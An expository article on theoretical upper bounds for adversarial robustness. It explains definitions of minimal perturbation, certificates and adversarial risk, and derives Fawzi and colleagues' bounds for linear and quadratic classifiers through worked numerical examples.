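# Limits on adversarial robustness: bounds for every classifier and bounds for linear and quadratic classifiers

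## What does a bound on robustness say, and about which classifiers?

A classifier is a rule that gives every possible input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail. In the early 2010s, researchers found that many trained classifiers give an input a different label after a very small, well-chosen change, called an adversarial perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two groups working independently, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy. It describes much of the following decade as a cycle in which new defences held against the known attacks and then failed against better ones.

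Repeated failures of defences don't show whether the defenders did something badly or attempted something impossible. Some theoretical work addresses this question by proving upper bounds on robustness. Some of these bounds hold only for a family of classifiers, meaning classifiers of one form. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves bounds for linear classifiers, which split the inputs along a flat boundary, and for quadratic classifiers, which may also use squares and products of the input's coordinates. Other bounds hold for any classifier. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) calls its bounds classification-agnostic.

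### Measuring robustness

A classifier divides the space of inputs into decision regions, one for each label, which meet at the decision boundary. When the input is a single number, the boundary can be a single point, which makes the calculations easy. Take a frost alarm that reads a temperature in degrees Celsius. The right label is "frost" below 0 and "no frost" at 0 or above, but a cautious manufacturer has set the alarm to signal frost below 2. Suppose five temperatures occur, all equally often.

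| Temperature | Right label | Alarm's label | Minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | frost | frost | 8 |
| −2 | frost | frost | 4 |
| 1 | no frost | frost | 1 |
| 4 | no frost | no frost | 2 |
| 9 | no frost | no frost | 7 |

The minimal perturbation is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's label for a given input. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ it is

$$\Delta(x) = \min \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) \neq f(x),$$

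where $\|r\|$ is the size of the change $r$. For the alarm this is simply the distance to 2. (Landing exactly on the boundary counts as a switch, a convention that the 2015 paper also adopts.) With images, "size" often means the Euclidean length of the list of pixel changes; with strings of bits it can mean the number of flipped bits. The choice is part of any theorem, and a bound for one measure of size does not carry over unaltered to another.

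Robustness is the minimal perturbation averaged over the data, here (8 + 4 + 1 + 2 + 7)/5 = 4.4 degrees. Some theorems use a percentile instead, such as the median, which is 4 degrees here. Risk is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier labels wrongly, here 1/5 = 20%, because it mislabels the reading at 1 °C. This definition of robustness doesn't depend on the correct labels, and risk doesn't depend on distances, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

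Adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which some change within a perturbation budget ε produces an error. If someone can shift the thermometer's reading by up to 3 degrees, the alarm fails at 1 °C, where it was already wrong, and at 4 °C, where a false reading of 1.9 °C sets it off. Its adversarial risk at ε = 3 is 40%.

### Impossibility results and certificates

An upper bound on robustness limits how robust any classifier in the family can be, and a lower bound on adversarial risk limits how low its risk can be at a given perturbation budget. Both bounds hold however the classifier was trained, provided it belongs to the family and meets the theorem's conditions.

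The two forms are closely related. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use the identity

$$\text{robustness} = \int_0^\infty \bigl(1 - \text{adversarial risk at budget } z\bigr)\,dz,$$

in which both quantities refer to the same kind of attack. At each budget $z$ the integrand is the share of inputs still out of the adversary's reach, and adding these shares up over all budgets recovers the average distance. A floor under adversarial risk at every budget therefore turns into a ceiling on robustness. The passage back is cruder. If the average distance is ρ, then at most a share ρ/ε of the inputs can lie farther than ε from trouble, so the adversarial risk is at least 1 − ρ/ε, which is informative only for budgets larger than ρ.

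A certificate is a radius around one input within which a fixed classifier's label provably stays the same, so it is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation at that input. Brau and colleagues explain how to obtain one from a Lipschitz constant $L$, a cap on how fast the classifier's score can change as the input moves. The certificate is the size of the score divided by $L$. Suppose the alarm's score is $x - 2$, with the label "no frost" when the score is zero or more. Then $L = 1$, and at 9 °C the score is 7, so the certificate is 7 degrees, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary. If we could show only that $L$ is at most 2, the certificate would be 3.5 degrees, which is valid but pessimistic. Certificates for deep networks usually have this problem, because multiplying the constants of the separate layers takes little computation but tends to overestimate $L$ badly.

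At 1 °C the alarm also has a certificate of 1 degree, which guarantees that the alarm stays wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) base a security argument on this in *Position*. They write that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, so it does not show whether an attacker has already altered the input.

Certificates and impossibility results are also compatible. A theorem can cap average robustness at 5 degrees while a certificate guarantees 7 degrees at one particular input. Attack algorithms provide a third kind of number, an upper bound on the minimal perturbation for one classifier at one input, which is the size of any label-changing perturbation the algorithm finds. Fawzi and colleagues (2015) note that their own numerical search guarantees only such an upper bound.

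### Three meanings of a successful attack

So far the adversary has tampered with the thermometer. Suppose that he warms the air instead, by up to 3 degrees. Starting from −2 °C he can bring the temperature to 0.5 °C, where there is no frost, while the alarm goes on signalling frost. The alarm is now wrong although its label never changed. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on what one compares the label with, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in the literature. Write $c$ for the true labelling and $x'$ for the perturbed input. The alarm then has three sets of figures:

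| Meaning | The attack succeeds when | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.5 | Adversarial risk, ε = 3 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x') \neq f(x)$ | 0% | 40% | 4.4 |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x') \neq c(x)$ | 20% | 40% | 4.2 |
| Error region | $f(x') \neq c(x')$ | 20% | 60% | 3.4 |

The prediction-change meaning does not depend on the true label. Under the corrupted-instance meaning, the classifier should recover the label of the original input, as with the doctored thermometer. Under the error-region meaning, the classifier's prediction is compared with the true label of the perturbed input, as with the warmed air. The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, in this example the temperatures from 0 up to 2, and the adversary tries to push the input into it.

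Diochnos and colleagues state that the corrupted-instance and error-region meanings agree if small changes never alter the true label. If the classifier is also right on every unperturbed input, prediction change agrees with both. The first assumption is plausible for imperceptible changes to photographs, which is perhaps why many papers do not specify which meaning they use. Even careful readers can interpret the same definition differently. The 2015 paper describes the original definition from Szegedy's group as the perturbation needed to misclassify an input, while Diochnos and colleagues list the same work under prediction change.

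Where the assumptions fail, the gap can be wide. Diochnos and colleagues study rules on strings of random bits that output "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 2 bits and the learned rule lists those 2 and 18 others. To change the learned rule's output on a typical string, an adversary must set all 20 listed bits to 1, which takes about 10 flips on average. To make the learned rule wrong, the adversary usually needs only to set the 2 relevant bits to 1. The right answer is then "yes", but the learned rule still outputs "no" because some of the 18 extra bits are 0. By their theorem, the error-region robustness in this case is at most 3 flips. Error-region robustness can also be the larger of the two. A perfect classifier has no error region, so its error-region robustness is infinite, even though small perturbations may change its predictions.

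The corrupted-instance distance is zero for an input that the classifier already gets wrong, and equals the prediction-change distance for any other input. Its average is therefore always at most the average prediction-change distance, so an upper bound on prediction-change robustness is also an upper bound on corrupted-instance robustness. Extending the bound to error-region robustness requires further assumptions.

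The bounds for linear and quadratic classifiers use prediction change, as does the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues for data that come from a smooth generator. Theorems that start from a classifier's existing mistakes and enlarge the set of them, such as those of Mahloujifar and colleagues, use the error region, though their paper also contains a prediction-change version. Work that computes the lowest possible adversarial risk from labelled data, such as *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025), uses the corrupted-instance meaning because it assumes the adversary cannot change the labels. Robust accuracy, the usual experimental score, also uses this meaning. It is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling the same way under every perturbation within the budget.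 The practical reason for using this meaning, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, is that true labels for the perturbed inputs are usually unavailable.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) uses a stricter definition, under which a perturbation is adversarial only if it changes the classifier's prediction but not the class assigned by a reference classifier, such as human vision. Ordinary mistakes therefore do not count as adversarial.

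### Why every theorem needs a condition

If the alarm's threshold is set to 1000 °C, it labels all five temperatures "frost", gets three of them wrong, and has a robustness of 998.8 degrees. A higher threshold makes it even more robust, and a classifier that ignores its input has no minimal perturbation, because no change can alter its label. So no finite upper bound on robustness, in the prediction-change sense, can hold unconditionally for every classifier. The 2015 paper mentions the constant classifier as an example of a robust but useless classifier. Cullen and colleagues note that such a classifier certifies every input but has low accuracy.

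Theorems rule out the constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, in different ways. For linear classifiers, the 2015 paper requires the boundary to lie no farther from the origin than the most distant possible data point. Its upper bound on robustness also includes a term that grows with the risk, so the bound is higher for inaccurate classifiers. The theorem for generated data uses class proportions instead. Its simplest version assumes that no label covers more than half of the data, and in the general version the guaranteed share of fragile inputs falls to zero as one label comes to cover all the data. Mahloujifar and colleagues assume that no label covers more than 99% in a corollary of their prediction-change version.

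Under the error-region meaning, the constant classifier is no longer an exception to the bounds. The alarm set to 1000 °C is wrong at every temperature from 0 to just under 1000, and the five inputs are on average only 1.6 degrees from a mistake. The perfect classifier is an exception because it makes no mistakes, so these theorems assume a minimum risk, such as 1%.

With corrupted instances, an unconditional lower bound is possible, but it can't exceed the risk of a constant classifier, whose adversarial risk equals its plain risk at every budget. For a classifier that always outputs the most common label, that risk is the share of inputs in the other classes, which is 40% in the frost example. How near the minimum adversarial risk comes to this cap depends on how close together the differently labelled inputs lie, so García Trillos and García Trillos take the distribution of each class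 as given.

### The limit of a family and a proved bound

A classifier is admissible if it meets the theorem's condition. The limit of a family on a given problem is the highest robustness that its admissible classifiers can reach or come arbitrarily close to. A proved bound is a number proved to be at least as high as that limit. The problem and the family determine the limit, but the proved bound also depends on how good the argument is.

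The five temperatures show the difference. Admit every classifier, of any shape, that labels all five correctly. An easy argument runs as follows: the adversary can always move an input onto the nearest of the five that has the other label. The distances are 7, 3, 3, 6 and 11, so the robustness is at most 6 degrees. This is a valid bound for all admissible classifiers, and a loose one. A better argument notes that the label must switch somewhere between −2 and 1, at a point $t$ say, and that the adversary can bring every input there. The average distance to $t$ is $(22 - t)/5$, which is at most 4.8. Thresholds set just above −2 come as near to 4.8 as one likes, so 4.8 is the limit. (They also leave the input at −2 with almost no protection, which an average does not reveal.)

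In real problems the limit can rarely be found exactly, so it is usually bounded from both sides. A theorem gives an upper bound. An admissible classifier with certificates gives a lower bound, because the family attains at least the average of those certificates over the data. For adversarial risk the directions reverse, because the limit is the lowest achievable value and a proved bound lies at or below it. García Trillos and García Trillos call a bound that equals this value sharp. They note that leaving some interactions between classes out of the calculation reduces the computation and keeps the bound valid, though it may no longer be sharp.

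If one family of classifiers contains another and the same condition applies to both, every admissible classifier in the smaller family is also admissible in the larger. The larger family's limit on robustness is therefore at least as high, and its lowest achievable adversarial risk is at most that of the smaller family. García Trillos and García Trillos state the inequality for adversarial risk with the set of all classifiers as the larger family, so their minimum is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of any classifier, including neural networks and kernel machines.

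The larger family's limit can equal the smaller family's. In the frost example, the limit is 4.8 degrees both for alarms with a single threshold and for all classifiers. The rule applies only when one family contains the other. If each family has members that the other lacks, the rule does not determine which has the higher limit, even if one looks much more complicated.

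## How robust can an accurate linear classifier be?

If a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, its robustness is at most half the distance between the two class means. Fawzi and colleagues proved this in a 2015 paper on linear and quadratic classifiers, published in a journal in 2018. The result follows from a lemma about any two-class classifier whose output limits how far an input can be from the decision boundary.

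### From scores to distances

Many two-class classifiers compute a number, the score, and take the label from its sign. Write $s(x)$ for the score, with label $+1$ when it is zero or more and $-1$ when it is negative. For the frost alarm, $s(x) = x - 2$, and $+1$ means "no frost". The lemma needs one condition, which the paper calls assumption (A): there are constants $\tau > 0$ and $0 < \gamma \le 1$ such that

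$$\Delta(x) \le \tau\,|s(x)|^{\gamma}$$

for every $x$ within distance $M$ of the origin, where $M$ is large enough to take in all the data. A small score then guarantees a nearby boundary. The alarm satisfies the condition with $\tau = \gamma = 1$. If its maker replaced the score by $(x-2)^3$, every label would stay the same, but a score of 0.001 would now occur 0.1 degrees from the boundary, and the condition would hold with $\gamma = 1/3$.

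Assumption (A) bounds the distance to the boundary from above, whereas a Lipschitz certificate, $|s(x)|/L$, bounds it from below. The constant classifier violates (A) because it has no boundary. For classifiers with a boundary, the condition is mild. Fawzi and colleagues cite results going back to Łojasiewicz in 1961 showing that it holds for all analytic functions (those that a power series describes near each point) on a closed and bounded region, and later work that gives $\gamma = 1$ for piecewise linear functions. Explicit values of $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are difficult to find, and without them the lemma gives no numerical bound.

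Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the shares of the two classes in the data, $E_+[s]$ and $E_-[s]$ their average scores, $R$ the risk, and $\|s\|_\infty$ the largest absolute score within distance $M$ of the origin. The lemma states that the robustness $\rho$ satisfies

$$\rho \le 4^{1-\gamma}\,\tau\,\bigl(p_+E_+[s] - p_-E_-[s] + 2\|s\|_\infty R\bigr)^{\gamma}.$$

The proof runs as follows.

1. Averaging assumption (A) over the data gives $\rho \le \tau\,E\bigl[|s|^\gamma\bigr]$.
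2. Because $t^\gamma$ is a concave function of $t$, Jensen's inequality moves the power outside the average. Fawzi and colleagues first split the data into four groups, by true class and by the sign of the score, and recombining the groups costs them the factor $4^{1-\gamma}$. Applying Jensen's inequality to all the data at once gives $E\bigl[|s|^\gamma\bigr] \le (E|s|)^\gamma$ directly, so the lemma also holds without the factor. For linear classifiers this makes no difference, because $\gamma = 1$.
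3. For a correctly labelled input, $|s|$ equals the true label times the score. For a wrongly labelled one it equals minus that product. The average of $|s|$ is therefore $p_+E_+[s] - p_-E_-[s]$ plus twice the contribution of the wrongly labelled inputs.
4. That contribution is at most $\|s\|_\infty R$, since no score exceeds $\|s\|_\infty$.

For the five temperatures, the true label times the score averages (8 + 4 − 1 + 2 + 7)/5 = 4. The mislabelled reading at 1 °C has a score of −1, which adds 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. The total is 4.4, exactly the alarm's robustness. All the slack in this example comes from step 4, which replaces the absolute score of this one error with the largest possible. With $M = 9$, that is 11, at −9 °C, and the bound becomes 4 + 2 × 11 × 0.2 = 8.4 degrees.

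### The bound for linear classifiers

A linear classifier has the score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the vector $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is the intercept. The distance from an input to the flat boundary has a closed form, which Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness*, a workshop version of the same work, write as

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

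Assumption (A) thus holds with equality, for $\tau = 1/\|w\|$ and $\gamma = 1$. Linearity also means that the average score of a class is the score of its average input. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means, the lemma becomes

$$\rho \le \frac{1}{\|w\|}\Bigl(w \cdot (p_+\mu_+ - p_-\mu_-) + b\,(p_+ - p_-) + 2\|s\|_\infty R\Bigr).$$

Three estimates remove $w$ and $b$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product with $w$ is at most $\|w\|$ times the length of $p_+\mu_+ - p_-\mu_-$. The theorem admits only classifiers with $|b| \le M\|w\|$, whose boundary lies no farther than $M$ from the origin, so the intercept term is at most $M\|w\|\,|p_+ - p_-|$. For the same reason no score exceeds $2M\|w\|$. The result is

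$$\rho \le \|p_+\mu_+ - p_-\mu_-\| + M\bigl(|p_+ - p_-| + 4R\bigr).$$

With equally common classes and no intercept, the largest score is at most $M\|w\|$, and the bound simplifies to

$$\rho \le \tfrac12\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\| + 2MR.$$

Fawzi and colleagues call the distance between the means the distinguishability of the classes for linear classifiers. It depends only on the data and tends to be small when the members of each class vary widely, as photographs of the same kind of object do when the object changes position, because the differences average out. The term $2MR$ allows for misclassified inputs, which raise the average robustness if they lie deep inside the wrong region. For inputs of length at most 1, a risk of 5% adds 0.1 to the bound.

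The proof uses nothing about how anyone found $w$ and $b$, so the bound holds for every training method, including training on adversarial examples.

### Images of lines

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with square images of $d$ pixels. Every image contains one complete line, vertical in class $+1$ and horizontal in class $-1$. They add a small brightness offset $a$ to every pixel of the vertical images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal images. Each class has $\sqrt d$ images, one for each position of the line. The values below are for $d = 25$ and $a = 0.02$.

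| Image | Background pixel | Line pixel | Sum of all pixels | Sum/√d − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical line | 0.02 | 1.02 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Horizontal line | −0.02 | 0.98 | 4.5 | −0.1 |

A person would tell the classes apart by the direction of the line and would hardly notice the offset. Averaging over the positions of the line removes the direction, so every pixel is 0.22 in the mean vertical image and 0.18 in the mean horizontal image. The two means differ by $2a$ in each of $d$ pixels, so they are $2a\sqrt d$ apart, and every zero-risk linear classifier has robustness at most $a\sqrt d$, which is 0.1 here.

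The score in the last column of the table attains this value. It is linear with every weight equal to $1/\sqrt d$, so $\|w\| = 1$ and the score is the signed distance to the boundary. Every image is on the correct side, at distance $a\sqrt d$. The intercept is −1, so the simplified formula does not apply, but at zero risk the general formula gives the same number when the classes are equally common. For this problem, the proved bound therefore equals the greatest robustness a zero-risk linear classifier can achieve.

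An adversary can change the label of a vertical image by subtracting 0.02 from each pixel, which leaves the line plainly visible. Fawzi and colleagues compare robustness with the distance from an input to the nearest input of the other class, and treat a perturbation a tenth of that distance as too small to change the true class. Any vertical image here is about 2.84 from any horizontal one, more than 28 times the robustness. A smaller offset reduces the robustness further, and at $a = 0$ no linear classifier is accurate, because the two class means coincide and a flat boundary that separated the classes would have to leave one mean on each side.

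If the classifier may mislabel one of the ten images, the general bound rises from 0.1 to about 1.0. Fawzi and colleagues computed the exact limit at each level of risk by enumerating every way a linear classifier can divide the images, and found that the bound is reasonably close to this limit but not tight when the risk is above zero. A linear classifier can achieve part of the increase. For example, a rule could label an image "vertical" when the pixels in its first column sum to at most 0.1. This rule mislabels only the image whose vertical line is in that column, and it has a robustness of 0.40. However, the other four vertical images lie on the boundary and have zero robustness.

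### Classifiers below the bound

At zero risk, with equally common classes, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is the only step that can lose anything. Without it the calculation is exact:

$$\rho = \tfrac12\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the difference of the means. A classifier attains the bound only if it separates the classes with a boundary perpendicular to the line joining their means. If accuracy requires a different direction, the limit of the family lies below the proved bound.

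*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) centres its analysis on the same angle. It compares a linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each input the label of the closer class mean and whose weight vector points along the difference of the means. When the data vary little in some direction, turning $w$ towards that direction changes almost no labels. In one example, the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Turning $w$ from 9 to 81 degrees relabels 0.2% of the inputs but reduces the average distance to the boundary to about a sixth of its earlier value. Tanay and Griffin also trained support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, and found that a weak penalty on large weights led to such tilting, while a very strong penalty brought the classifier close to the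 nearest-centroid rule. Within the limit set by the bound, a linear classifier's robustness therefore depends a good deal on how it is trained.

Tanay and Griffin also give a task on which a linear classifier is robust. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is entirely black or entirely white. Their support vector machine separated the classes perfectly, with nearly equal weights on the right half and weights near zero on the left. The class means differ by 1 in each of the 5,000 pixels on the right, so equal weights there put the boundary about 35 from each mean, which is half the distance between them. The smallest perturbation that changes the label turns the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

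The number of pixels does not by itself make a linear classifier fragile, and $d$ does not appear in the theorem. An influential explanation by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed high dimension, because many tiny changes to the coordinates add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score of the original input also grows with the dimension. When they enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the error rate stayed at 2.7%. The perturbation needed to mislabel 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the side of the image, and was no harder to see.

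Whether a classifier's robustness counts as small depends on what it is compared with. If the data are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and a flat boundary through the centre determines the true labels, the linear classifier with that boundary has robustness 0.80 in any number of dimensions. This is half the distance between the class means. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) describes linear classifiers as robust on data of this general kind, because the share of inputs within distance $r$ of the boundary is proportional to $r$. In the Gaussian case, that share is about 8% for $r = 0.1$. But 0.80 is small compared with the length of a typical input, which is near $\sqrt d$, or 50 when $d = 2500$.

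### Random noise

Linear classifiers withstand random noise much better than adversarial perturbations. Fawzi and colleagues measure robustness to random noise by drawing perturbations of a fixed length in uniformly random directions and finding the length at which a small share, say 1%, change the label. They prove that this length, averaged over the data, is the adversarial robustness multiplied by a factor of order $\sqrt d$. A random direction in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $w$, so only about $1/\sqrt d$ of the perturbation's length moves the input towards or away from the boundary. The perturbation therefore has to be about $\sqrt d$ times longer. For $d = 2500$ and a share of 1%, their constants give a factor between 15 and 34. In line images of that size with $a = 0.002$, the adversarial robustness is 0.1, while random noise must have an average length of at least 1.5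 to change the label in 1% of draws.

None of this raises the adversarial bound, because an adversary who knows $w$ has no reason to choose a direction at random. The best direction is $w$ or $-w$ for every input, so the same pattern of changes works for a whole class. Even partial control over the direction removes most of the protection that a random direction gives. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, let the adversary choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. For linear classifiers, this perturbation is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the minimal one. With 1% of the dimensions, the adversary therefore needs only about ten times the minimum, which may still be imperceptible in a complex image. They prove a similar relation for nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly.

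A comparable gap exists in linear regression, where the output is a number rather than a label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers Gaussian inputs and predictors that must withstand all but a fixed fraction of perturbations. The extra error from this requirement shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, but the extra error from having to withstand every perturbation does not.

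### Beyond linear classifiers on raw inputs

As Fawzi and colleagues point out, people seldom apply linear classifiers directly to pixels, but first compute features of the image, for example with the early layers of a neural network, and classify those. The theorem then limits the distance to the boundary in feature space. This limit is hard to convert into a distance between images, because the map from images to features is usually neither smooth nor invertible.

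As a function of the pixels, such a system is a nonlinear classifier, so the linear theorem doesn't limit its robustness. The theorem's proof requires the average score of a class to equal the score of the class mean, which is generally false when the score is not linear. For the line images, the linear bound shrinks to zero with the offset $a$, but for $d = 25$ the vertical and horizontal images are always more than 2.8 apart. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a nonlinear classifier could be both accurate and robust on these images. The general lemma can give a bound only for families of classifiers with known values of $\tau$ and $\gamma$, which Fawzi and colleagues also derive for quadratic classifiers.

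## Does allowing quadratic classifiers raise the limit?

Accurate linear classifiers are fragile on the images of lines because a flat boundary can use only the faint difference in brightness between the two classes. A quadratic classifier multiplies pixel values, so its score can depend on which pixels are bright at the same time, which differs between vertical and horizontal lines. For the 25-pixel images with an offset of 0.02, allowing quadratic classifiers raises the limit at zero risk from 0.1 to at least 1.41. Fawzi and colleagues also proved an upper bound for quadratic classifiers on any data, but it is much looser than their linear bound and almost uninformative for the real images in their experiments.

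### The form of the classifier

The theorem covers scores of the form

$$s(x) = x^{\mathsf T}Ax = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,x_i x_j,$$

where $A$ is a symmetric matrix with one weight for every pair of coordinates. Some small neural networks have scores of this kind. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, study networks whose units raise their input to a fixed power. With one hidden layer, squared inputs and no constant terms, the difference between two class scores is exactly $x^{\mathsf T}Ax$.

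A suitable rotation of the coordinates leaves only squares, so the score becomes $\lambda_1 z_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d z_d^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $A$. If all the eigenvalues were positive, no input would have a negative score and the classifier would be constant. The theorem therefore requires at least one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

It also requires that the largest eigenvalue and the most negative one differ in size by at most a factor $K$, which limits how unevenly the classifier can split inputs between the two labels. For the score $z_1^2 - z_2^2$, $K$ is 1 and each label covers half the plane. For $100z_1^2 - z_2^2$, $K$ is 100 and only inputs within about 6 degrees of the $z_2$ axis are labeled −1. The bound grows with $K$ to allow for classifiers like this one, which are close to constant.

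### Deriving the bound

The derivation starts from assumption (A), under which a small score guarantees a nearby boundary. Take an input with a positive score, and let $-\nu$ be the most negative eigenvalue. An adversary can push the input a distance $t$ along the corresponding coordinate, away from zero. This lowers the score by at least $\nu t^2$, so a push of length $\sqrt{s(x)/\nu}$ is always enough to reach the boundary. For a negative score the adversary uses the largest eigenvalue in the same way. Assumption (A) therefore holds with $\gamma = 1/2$, and

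$$\Delta(x) \le \sqrt{|s(x)|/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the smaller of $|\lambda_{\min}|$ and $\lambda_{\max}$. The square root appears because the score grows with the square of distance.

The general lemma also needs the average score of each class. The class mean determines this average for a linear score, but the average of $x^{\mathsf T}Ax$ depends on the average products $E[x_i x_j]$, which form the class's second-moment matrix, $C_+$ or $C_-$. Fawzi and colleagues measure the distinguishability of the classes by the nuclear norm $\|p_+C_+ - p_-C_-\|_*$, which for a symmetric matrix is the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues. It equals the largest gap in average score, weighted by the class shares, that any $A$ with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 can produce. Similarly, the distance between the means is the largest gap in average score that a linear score with $\|w\| =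 1$ can produce.

The lemma then gives

$$\rho \le 2\sqrt{K\bigl(\|p_+C_+ - p_-C_-\|_* + 2M^2R\bigr)}.$$

Fawzi and colleagues print $M$ where this formula has $M^2$. Their proof uses the inequality $|x^{\mathsf T}Ax| \le \|A\|M$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $A$, but $x$ appears twice in the score, so the right-hand side should be $\|A\|M^2$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every distance grows by a factor of 255, and every term under the root should grow by a factor of 255². With $M$ in the formula, the risk term grows only by a factor of 255, so the printed inequality can fail for large $M$. The two versions agree at $M = 1$, the value used in their experiments.

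The factor 2 in front of the root is the lemma's unnecessary factor $4^{1-\gamma}$, and dropping it halves the bound.

### Line images again

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the theorem on line images of 2 × 2 pixels, numbered down the columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_3 \\ x_2 & x_4 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the offset $a$ is zero, every pixel has the same average in both classes. The average products differ:

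| Pair of pixels | Average product, vertical lines | Average product, horizontal lines |
|---|---|---|
| Same column | 1/2 | 0 |
| Same row | 0 | 1/2 |
| Diagonally opposite | 0 | 0 |

Their quadratic classifier adds the products within columns and subtracts the products within rows:

$$s(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_4 = (x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3).$$

In the factored form, each bracket is a difference between diagonally opposite pixels, so the offset cancels. The score is 1 for both vertical images and −1 for both horizontal ones, whatever the value of $a$. To reach the boundary, an adversary must make two diagonally opposite pixels equal. They differ by 1, so the smallest perturbation moves each by 1/2 and has length $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. In the resulting image, one corner is bright, the opposite corner is dark and the other two are mid-grey, so the image looks as much like a horizontal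 line as a vertical one. By comparison, the most robust accurate linear classifier has robustness $2a$, which is 0.1 for $a = 0.05$.

No accurate classifier can have an average minimal perturbation much above 0.71 on this task. Each vertical image can be paired with a horizontal one at distance $\sqrt{2 + 16a^2}$, and an accurate classifier must change its label somewhere on the straight line between them. The minimal perturbations of the two images therefore add up to at most that distance, so the average over all the images is at most half of it, which is 0.714 for $a = 0.05$. The limit for quadratic classifiers thus lies between 0.707 and 0.714.

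The same idea works on the 5 × 5 images. The score is the sum of the squared pixel totals of the columns minus the same sum for the rows. It is 20 for every vertical image and −20 for every horizontal one. The resulting classifier has a robustness of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, and the pairing argument shows that no accurate classifier can exceed 1.42.

The theorem's bound is far above these values. In the 2 × 2 task with $a = 0.05$, the nuclear norm of $C_+ - C_-$ is $2 + 8a = 2.4$. The classes are equally common, so the bound is $2\sqrt{1.2} \approx 2.19$, three times the true limit. Part of the gap comes from the unnecessary factor of 2. Most of the rest comes from the first step of the derivation, which lets the adversary change only one of the rotated coordinates. The score is $z_1^2 - z_4^2$, and each vertical image lies at $z_1 = \pm1$, $z_4 = 0$. Bringing the score to zero by changing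 $z_4$ alone takes a perturbation of length 1, but changing both coordinates by a half takes only 0.71.

### Terms the theorem leaves out

A score $x^{\mathsf T}Ax$ has no linear or constant term, so it is the same for $x$ and $-x$. If one class consists of the negatives of the other, a linear classifier may separate them by a large margin, while every classifier in the theorem's family gets half of the inputs wrong. The theorem's family therefore doesn't contain the linear classifiers, and its limit can be lower than theirs. The family of all quadratic classifiers, with linear and constant terms allowed, contains every linear classifier, so its limit can never be lower than the linear limit.

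The classifiers people train usually have some of these extra terms. A support vector machine compares the input $x$ with selected training examples $x_i$ using a function called a kernel, adds up the results and then adds an offset $b$. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) and *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) both give the polynomial kernel of degree 2 as $(x_i \cdot x + c)^2$. Expanding the square gives a quadratic term, a linear term $2c\,x_i\cdot x$ and a constant. Setting $c$ to zero removes the linear term but leaves the offset.

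Ranzato and Zanella's worked example has $c = 0$, two coordinates and an offset of about 3.33. The eigenvalues of its quadratic part are close to 0.070 and −0.066, so $K$ would be only about 1.06. But the offset puts the boundary about 7 units from the origin, while the boundary of every classifier in the theorem's family passes through the origin. Some simple tasks also need an offset. For example, separating two classes on concentric spheres around the origin takes a score such as $\|x\|^2 - b$.

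The first step of the derivation still works when the classifier also has linear and constant terms. The adversary moves along the coordinate with the most negative eigenvalue, in whichever direction keeps the linear part of the change from helping the classifier. But the average scores now include a linear contribution, so a bound must also limit the linear weights relative to the eigenvalues. A bound obtained this way grows without limit as the eigenvalues shrink and the classifier becomes nearly linear, even though the linear theorem gives a finite bound for the linear classifier itself.

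### Experiments on digits and photographs

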